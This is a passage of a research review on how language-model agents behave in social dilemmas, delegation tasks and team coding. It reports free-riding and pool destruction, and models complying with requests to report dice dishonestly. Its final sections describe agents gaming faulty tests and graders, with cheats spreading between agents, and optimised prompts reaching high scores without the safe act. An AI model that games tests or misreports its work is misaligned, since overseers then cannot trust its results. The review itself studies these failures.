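Across all eleven models that Borah tested, the survival rate was 34.5% lower with a boss than with equal agents, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie. The most striking case was GPT-5, which shared the pool without trouble while the limit applied but destroyed it in every run once the limit was gone.

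Selfishness alone does not explain these kings' behaviour, because a selfish king with any patience would have kept the pool alive. Suppose the other three take $15 each, leaving $75. A king that takes all of it gets a payoff of 25 and ends the game. A king that takes $15 gets a payoff of 20, and the pool grows back to $120. If the king does this for 11 rounds and takes everything left in the twelfth, its total payoff is 245. In surviving runs, the GPT-4o and o3 kings did something similar, taking little at first and a large share in the last round. The prompt told them how many rounds were left, so this is the last-round defection that theory predicts. The pool's survival therefore does not prove that the king cared about the other players.

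The models that failed often did so despite understanding the game. When Borah asked six of them separately whether to take the money or preserve the pool over several rounds, all scored between 92% and 96%. In another test, o4-mini spotted every false announcement about the size of the pool, yet its groups still collapsed almost at once.

Which model does better here also depends on the score used. Borah's efficiency measure is highest when the group takes $60 a round, the most that a full pool can replace. But money left in the pool is worth more to the group than money taken out. Among equal agents, GPT-4o took less than $60 a round and had a lower efficiency than GPT-5 (0.81 against 1) but a higher total payoff (1,052 against 925).

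### Long tasks with current models

Most of these games give the model a short list of actions and exact payoffs. Guo and colleagues used cleaning and harvesting games, which are closer to real work, and tested models that included some from autumn 2026. Teams of five agents played five trials of up to 400 steps each on the same map. The agents could not talk to each other, and each was told in its prompt that only its own apples counted towards its score. Between trials, each agent kept a record of the rules it had discovered and a short list of lessons it had written.

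In the cleaning game, teams of copies of one model mostly improved after the first trial, once they had worked out which tools removed which kind of waste. But in nearly every team, fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning. This could be a sensible division of labour, so Guo and colleagues also measured total cleaning. The Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B teams kept their cleaning and earnings high. The GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash teams cleaned less in later trials and earned less, which looks like free-riding.

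The lessons the agents wrote show how this happens. In one trial, a copy of GPT-6 Luna ate 39 apples without cleaning anything and noted that concentrating on the orchard had worked well. Another copy in the same team cleared 49 patches of waste and ate no apples. Each agent saw only its own score, so the first had little evidence that its apples depended on the second's cleaning.

In the harvesting game, no team kept the orchard alive for a full trial, even though the prompt explained that a patch eaten bare never grows back. Claude Opus 5.5 delayed the collapse longest and earned the most, 13.5 points per agent, compared with 10.2 for GPT-6 Sol and 8.3 to 9.3 for the rest. About half of its lead over GPT-6 Sol came from eating more apples (roughly 16 against 14), and the other half from picking them when they were worth more.

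Even this restraint faded after the second trial, when the Claude teams' orchards lasted longest. From the third trial on, almost every agent concluded that the others would take whatever it left. All five agents were copies of the same model, but nobody had told them. An agent that knew this would have had good reason to consider what would happen if all five held back.

Claude Opus 5.5 was also the model that kept cleaning in the mixed teams described earlier but gave up its restraint in the orchard, even though it had the same partners in both games. Its share of the cleaning grew from trial to trial, although it could see that one agent never cleaned. Some of the other agents did clean. With only three maps for each game, the size of these differences is uncertain.

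### Why rankings of laboratories don't hold up

In these experiments, models differ widely on the same test, and the same model's behaviour can change a lot with the story, the partner or the powers it has. Which company's models are the most cooperative therefore depends on the test. GPT-4o-mini had the highest score in MoralSim, yet as king it ruined the shared pool within a round or two. Llama 3.3 70B contributed more than any other model in the public goods game with sanctions, but as king it ruined the pool just as reliably.

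The evolutionary test by Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) shows how much a ranking can depend on wording. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents using these strategies competed in populations of 12, where successful types replaced unsuccessful ones until only one type remained. Cooperation had the advantage in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. The table shows how often the aggressive type took over after starting with 8 of the 12 places. If success made no difference, it would take over 67% of the time.

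| Model | Direct request | Game disguised as a real situation | Strategy revised after self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 32% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22% | 46% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 65% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 60% | 62% |

Claude's strategies resisted aggression best with the first two prompts and came third with the last. Zúñiga Bolívar calls the provider the strongest correlate of the outcome but warns against treating it as the cause, partly because each model turned its own strategies into code. The researcher also told the models which attitude to adopt, so a low figure may mean only that a model writes poor aggressive strategies. With the direct request, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned less than half as much as its cooperative ones.

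Mistakes had a more consistent effect. In populations that started with equal numbers of each type, flipping 10% of moves at random made aggressive strategies take over more often in all 12 combinations.

Willis and colleagues reached a gloomier conclusion about newer models, and Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that population size or the selection method may explain the difference. The difference between the games seems at least as likely an explanation. Zúñiga Bolívar's strategies met in pairs for 1,000 rounds, which left plenty of time to retaliate against a defector. Willis and colleagues' strategies played for 20 rounds in groups of up to 64, where retaliation affects the whole group.

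The designs differ in several other ways that make direct comparison risky.

| Study | Goal or attitude given | Other players | Length | What the model could look back on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backmann and colleagues | none | mostly fixed programs | repeated | last 3 rounds |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | none | copies | 15 rounds | last 5 rounds |
| Shi and colleagues | maximise own payout | promises only | 1 round | nothing |
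| Liu and colleagues | maximise long-term total | copies | up to 500 rounds | 0 to 80 rounds |
| Borah | none | copies | up to 12 rounds | summary of earlier rounds |
| Guo and colleagues | own score | copies or other models | 5 trials of up to 400 steps | recent steps, discovered rules and own lessons |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | aggressive, cooperative or neutral | strategies by the same model | 1,000 rounds | whatever the written strategy uses |

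### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

The title *Corrupted by Reasoning* suggests that reasoning makes models less cooperative, but the paper's evidence is mixed. The paper tested o3-mini, a reasoning model, at three levels of effort. As effort increased, its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6. Free-riding fell from 7% to zero and then rose to 30%, although the last figure comes from a single run. The reasoning models also differed from the others in many ways besides reasoning, including their training.

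Liu and colleagues made a fairer test of reasoning by asking the same model for decisions with and without a written explanation first. Without the explanation, cooperation generally held up better as memory grew. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round without an explanation and in 6.9% of rounds with one. This is better evidence that reasoning can do harm, but it comes from older open-weight models. The largest effects also come from the game in which each model did worst.

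The newer results do not fit a general rule about the effect of reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned before acting and did best in both of Guo and colleagues' games. GPT-6 Sol also reasoned but drifted into free-riding, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did the same with its reasoning switched off.

Reasoning may help a model find its best reply to the situation as the prompt presents it, which would explain most of these results. The best reply is to free-ride in an anonymous group with no sanctions, to defect against a partner with a long record of defection, and to wait before taking from a pool that regrows, provided that others wait too. Testing this explanation would require running the same current model with reasoning on and off in two games, one where patience benefits a selfish player and one where it does not.

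## Telling responsible behaviour from habit

An agent that cooperates in a test may be responding to the payoffs, or it may be repeating what it does in any similar-looking game. The two look the same until the payoffs or the partners change. Self-play is especially bad at distinguishing them, because copies of an agent with a fixed habit can make the same moves as copies of an agent that has worked out its best reply.

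### Contributions that ignore the risk

Huynh and colleagues designed their experiments to tell responsible behaviour from habit. In their collective-risk game, each player has 40 units, and the group must contribute an average of 20 per player to reach the target. Reaching it benefits the group only if the risk of catastrophe is above one half. They ran 3,950 games with five models: Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5.

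In self-play, four of the models gave roughly 20 units per player at every positive level of risk, from 10% to 100%. Grok gave about 35. In an earlier experiment with people under the same rules, half of the groups reached the target at 90% risk and none did at 10%. At zero risk, where contributing is a pure loss, GPT-5.6 Luna gave nothing, but the other four models gave 18 to 37 units per player.

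Much of this is not visible in success rates. Gemini and Grok groups both reached the target every time, but Gemini players kept 20 units each and Grok players only 5. Qwen players typically gave 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so only 2% of their groups succeeded.

Strong aversion to risk could explain why a model gives the same amount at a 10% risk as at 90%, but not why it gives anything when the risk is zero. The wording of the prompt is another possible explanation. Players were told that the group "must" reach the target, but were given no individual goal. Average contributions changed little with neutral wording, but changed a lot when the prompt added that only the player's own cash mattered.

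| Model | Zero risk, neutral wording | Zero risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Some of the pointless giving may therefore come from models that had no stated goal and assumed the task was to reach the target. That doesn't explain the giving in the 10% column. If the other five players give exactly 20 each, a player that gives nothing can expect 36 units (a 90% chance of keeping 40), compared with 20 for giving its share. Claude Haiku and Gemini gave their share anyway. Only Luna gave little at low risk and the fair share at high risk. Huynh and colleagues tried only one phrasing of the selfish goal and no version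 that asked players to maximise the group's payoff, so stating any goal might have had some of the same effect.

In separate calls that had no effect on play, the researchers asked the models which of two plans paid more on average, giving 2 units every round or giving nothing. Claude Haiku, Gemini and Luna mostly answered correctly and adjusted their answers as the risk changed, but they hardly changed their contributions, so misunderstanding the game does not fully explain how they played.

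### Scripted partners and mixed groups

An agent that plays almost the same way every round may still be following a conditional rule. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), people programmed agents to play a similar game. Most of the agents gave much the same amount in every round, but only 16 of the 284 participants had programmed an agent that would do so whatever the others did. The rest had written conditions that the other agents seldom triggered.

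Huynh and colleagues had one model play with five scripted partners that always gave 0, always gave 2, always gave 4, or copied the group. The models played exactly optimally in 186 of 1,000 such games, and in all 186 the optimum was the fair share that they tended to give anyway. The type of partner affected how much most models gave, but the risk had almost no effect.

An agent that doesn't know its partners are scripted may sensibly give something at first to find out how they behave. That reason no longer applies once the outcome is settled. Five partners that always give 4 reach the target by themselves in six rounds, and with five that give nothing, the group cannot reach it. Claude Haiku, Gemini and Luna almost stopped giving once the result was certain, while Qwen gave another 8 to 12 units and Grok another 11 to 16. The prompt listed past contributions without adding them up, so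 arithmetic errors may explain some of the continued giving.

In mixed groups, a habit that looks harmless can cause a failure. Groups made up only of Gemini players never missed the target, but they gave exactly what was needed and so had no margin. With one Qwen player in the group, they succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude Haiku or Grok gave more than necessary and could make up for Qwen's missing contribution. Generosity also led to free-riding. Luna cut its contribution to 10.5 units when it played with five Grok players.

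Which habit spreads depends on the size of the population. Suppose a Qwen player joins five Gemini players at a risk of 90% and withholds its last 2 units, so the group just misses the target. The expected payoff is then 2 units for each Gemini player and 2.2 for the Qwen player. If these six are the whole population, Qwen earns the most and the others copy it. In a population of 30, Gemini players mostly play in groups without Qwen, where they earn 20 units each, so copying favours Gemini.

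Huynh and colleagues found this pattern when they simulated imitation using the payoffs from their games. In a population of six, selection favoured Qwen, and at 90% risk the groups reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if models had been picked at random. In a population of 30, selection favoured Gemini at risks of 50% and 90%, and the switch from Qwen to Gemini came at a population of only seven or eight. At 10% risk, selection favoured Qwen at both population sizes. The winners changed when selection was weak or when the researchers removed one of the models, so the results apply to this set of models rather than to cooperation in general.

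### Paying to warn someone else

Everyone can see contributions to a pool, but much responsible work is hard to see, such as checking a plan that another agent will carry out. This creates an incentive problem that economists call *moral hazard*, in which effort burdens the agent who makes it, while others can't observe it well and get most of the benefit. Malenfant (2026) turned this problem into a game for language models in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*.

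Each of two agents has to choose among several options, one of which is unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, and doing so lowers its own payoff by k. An agent that does this also gives up the chance to answer a question of its own, worth 0.35, but it can then post a warning before both make their final choices.

In one design, a scripted partner ensures that everything else goes right. The model gets 0.15 for a correct final choice in any case. There is also a team reward of 1, which the pair receives only if both final choices are correct, and the model's share of it is α. Its payoffs are

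paying: 0.15 + α − k

not paying: 0.15 + 0.35

so a selfish model pays only if

α > 0.35 + k

At a cost of 0.1, the model needs at least 45% of the team reward to justify paying on its own payoff alone, but the pair as a whole gains at much smaller shares. If the model's share, α, is 0.25, paying lowers its payoff by 0.2 and raises its partner's by 0.9 (three quarters of the team reward, plus 0.15 for the partner's own correct choice). A concern weight of about 0.22 is then enough to make the model pay.

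Malenfant varied the cost and the share over 3,015 decisions per model. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the selfish boundary almost exactly, with an average error of 0.013. It never paid when paying would have lost it 0.05 and always paid when paying would have gained it 0.05. Claude Opus 4.8 looks nearly as selfish by its average error of 0.030, but it paid in 46.3% of all decisions where paying lowered its payoff, and in only 14.8% of those where the loss was 0.05. So it must have paid more often when the loss was larger, which neither selfishness nor a fixed concern weight would predict.

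Claude Fable 5 revealed the hazard in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so lowered its own payoff. All three models scored 100% on separate questions about which action had the higher payoff, so Fable could do the arithmetic. In some of its explanations, it acknowledged the loss and prioritised keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice. This is responsible behaviour by the definition used for the relaying devices. It may still be a habit, because Fable's choices changed little with the cost or the share. Testing a cost above 0.8 would help distinguish the two, because revealing the hazard would then lower the pair's total payoff, and an agent that cared about the total would stop doing it.

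### The same model with a live partner

In Malenfant's other design, two copies of a model played the whole game, and the results for Sol and Fable reversed. Fable paid 55.6% of the time when finding the hazard was free, 5.6% when it cost 0.15, and never when it cost 0.40. Sol paid 98.9% of the time at 0.15 and 70% at 0.30.

The payoffs may explain this. Suppose the copies share the team reward equally, pass on what they learn and heed warnings. Without a warning, an agent picks the option that looks best, which in this game is always the unsafe one. The cost then determines which game the copies are playing.

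| Cost of finding the hazard | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.35 | −0.10 | stag hunt |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 | −0.20 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.40 | deadlock |

At a cost of 0.1, an agent should pay only if it is more than 90% sure that the other will pay too. Paying alone lowers its payoff by 0.45 and gains the partner only 0.15, so even an agent that weighted both payoffs equally would hold back if it expected to be the only one paying. Fable's reversal is therefore compatible with real concern for its partner, if it doubted that the partner would pay. That doubt would have been justified, because Fable's pairs never succeeded. The reversal may also have a more mundane explanation, since at this cost only about half of Fable's episodes were in the required format, and it hardly ever passed on the hazards it had paid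 to find.

Sol kept paying until the cost was around 0.30, the point at which both agents paying stops being better than neither paying. A selfish agent would not pay above 0.15, because beyond that cost it gains by not paying even if it is certain that its partner will pay. Sol behaved as a universalising agent would, or one that treated the pair's score as its own. The scripted design alone would have made Sol look like the selfish model and Fable like the responsible one.

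### Good results without the responsible act

Malenfant also used an automatic method to improve the models' prompts, rewarding changes that raised the game's score. For the model Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22% to 100%, while the proportion of agents that paid to look for the hazard fell from 51% to 0.3%. The new prompts told the agents to assume that the option with the highest visible value was unsafe and take the next best, which was always right in the training games. When Malenfant made the hazard's position random, success dropped to 12.5%, and when the lowest-valued option was the unsafe one, it dropped to zero.

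A different training method avoided this. It used sets of games that looked identical to the agents but had different hazards, so no rule based on appearances could solve them all. It also credited a payment only if the warning improved the outcome. Muse then paid every time and succeeded in all three versions of the game.

### Tests for a cooperative agent

- *Remove the stakes.* Set the risk to zero, or raise the cost of helping until it exceeds the benefit to everyone. Run the test with and without a stated goal, because an agent with no goal may treat any target in the prompt as an order.
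- *Offer a pointless contribution.* Let the agent keep giving after the outcome is certain, and show it the running total so that a mistake in addition can't pass for generosity.
- *Script the partners.* Include some that behave in extreme ways. GPT-4o, for instance, kept cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma where it moved second and had already seen the other player defect, as Lu and colleagues report. Against cooperators, nobody would have noticed.
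- *Mix the agents.* Replace one copy at a time with another model, and record each agent's payoff as well as the group's success.
- *Check comprehension separately.* Ask which action pays more in calls that don't affect the game. If the agent gets this wrong, its play says little about what it values.
- *Move the clues.* Besides the names and order of the actions, vary any visible feature that gives away the right answer, as the highest value did in Malenfant's training games.

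### Is a cooperative habit a fault?

The models in CoopEval were told to maximise their own points, and nearly all defected in single-round games. This seems hard to reconcile with models giving away half their money when there was no risk to avert. The instruction explains part of the difference, since a similar one almost eliminated zero-risk giving by Claude Haiku and Gemini. The form of the game probably matters too. With a target of 120 units, six players and ten rounds, a model can work out a fair share of 2 units per round without considering the risk. A one-shot prisoner's dilemma has no such obvious share. The two studies also used different models, so nobody has yet shown that the same model both defects in single-round games and gives at zero risk.

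Giving the fair share at every level of risk can be a reasonable policy for a designer who doesn't trust the agent's judgement. At 10% risk, players in a group that reaches the target each end up with 16 units less than they would expect if everyone gave nothing. At 90% risk, they end up with 16 units more. If these were the only two situations, the habit would be worth having whenever the 90% risk was more common. The case would be stronger if missing the target also harmed people outside the group, or if an agent free to calculate might calculate badly.

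The case weakens when the agent moves to settings its designer did not anticipate. A seller's agent with a habit of cooperating would help keep prices high, and an agent like Grok makes it easier for others to contribute less. A habit is safer if it depends on something closely connected to other people's welfare. "Warn others of hazards" will go wrong less often than "contribute when there is a pool", though it too can lead to warnings that aren't worth giving.

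### Do the games predict real work?

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, compared how 41 open-weight models played six games with how well teams of the same models did research. The teams analysed synthetic datasets, for example to detect anomalies in sensor readings, and wrote reports while drawing on a shared budget. The researchers ran 17,388 of these projects and scored the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness.

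After adjusting for general ability, behaviour in the games predicted the scores, but not in a consistent direction. Models that made more effort in a game where the lowest effort by any player determines everyone's payoff wrote reports that were more accurate but less complete and of lower quality. Models that gave more to their group in a public-goods game wrote reports that were of higher quality but less accurate and less complete.

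The most consistent predictor was how much a model drew from a shared pool in a game where ten players, in two teams of five, use the pool to improve their own work. Models that drew more wrote worse reports by all three measures. Kumar and colleagues treat this as evidence that conserving resources helps. But by the game's formula, if all players draw the same amount, both teams fail unless each player draws at least 6 of a possible 10 units. A model that drew 3 would have looked thrifty but harmed its team, so drawing less is not always more cooperative.

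The statistical evidence is also weaker than the number of projects suggests. A model's behaviour in the games is the same in all its projects, so there are only 41 cases to compare, and the analysis uses 11 characteristics of each model to predict its scores. The prediction formula has no term for other differences between models, so its reported margins of error are too small. The games are quick (all six take 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 for one project) and may help to exclude models that cannot coordinate at all. Choosing between two competent models would still require a trial on the actual work.

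### When people delegate the choice

Agents usually act for someone, so their behaviour also depends on what that person asks for. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), people played the six-player game at 90% risk, either directly or through simple programs.

| Who played | Groups | Groups reaching the target |
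|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 67% |
| Programs that people chose from a list of five | 15 | 87% |
| Programs that people customised | 8 | 88% |
| Three people and three programs | 16 | 69% |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation works as a commitment, because nobody can change the program mid-game out of temptation or anger. But there were few groups, and if delegation made no difference, chance would give the two delegating treatments an advantage this large about one time in six.

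*Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, reports the participants' views. Most would have preferred to play the game themselves next time. In mixed groups that failed, 80% of the people thought the humans had contributed more than the programs, although the programs had contributed very slightly more.

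In the larger experiment by Terrucha and colleagues, 460 people took part in groups of four. When players could give any whole number from 0 to 4 each round, 91% of the groups that played for themselves reached the target, compared with about half of those that delegated. The delegating groups gave about enough on average, but some overshot and others fell short because no one could correct course. Falling just short is the worst result, since the players have given money and may still lose the rest. But after a failed game, people who delegated programmed their agents to give more in the next one, while groups that played for themselves tended to give up.

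These participants had to specify what their agent would do. People who give an agent only a general aim may behave much worse. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they had to write a rule for a machine, about 75% asked for honest reports. When they could just turn a dial between accuracy and profit, only about 15% chose full accuracy.

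Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in plain language. When asked to cheat fully, about half of the human agents refused, even though refusing lost them money. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly complied. Explicit prohibitions reduced compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. These models are old, so the rates may not apply to current ones. But a test in which nobody asks the agent to misbehave misses one of the main ways misbehaviour begins.

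### Cheating that spreads between agents

Other agents' work can affect an agent much as a bad instruction does. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems that each included a faulty test no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Agents cheated if they passed the faulty test.

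Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A single sentence in the instructions could start the cheating. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 single agents cheated without seeing anyone else do it. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

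Many agents still cheated after an earlier cheat had been caught. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, and that the record also shows them how to cheat, since it contains the only code that passes. Both probably contribute. Permission would explain why the labels had a large effect on identical code, but it is unlikely to explain why agents copied rejected code.

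The timing of warnings mattered too. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82% did if the record had already marked it as accepted. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar case, in which Google DeepMind set 100 Gemini agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a way to fool the grader, and the trick spread in 27 minutes, even though a quarter of the agents reported it. According to Vaid, those agents had no way to stop it.

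Vaid's agents were not playing a social dilemma with known payoffs, so the experiments don't show that free-riding would spread the same way. Cheating also didn't spread on every problem. In networks of 256 agents, it rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on another. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% versus 32%. Starting new conversations between tasks may therefore be an easy precaution.

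About four fifths of the agents were copies of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. An operator would want an agent to ignore what its teammates do here, although the same trait would be a weakness in a game that requires it to respond to defectors. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. An operator should therefore repeat the test with the models and tasks it intends to use.
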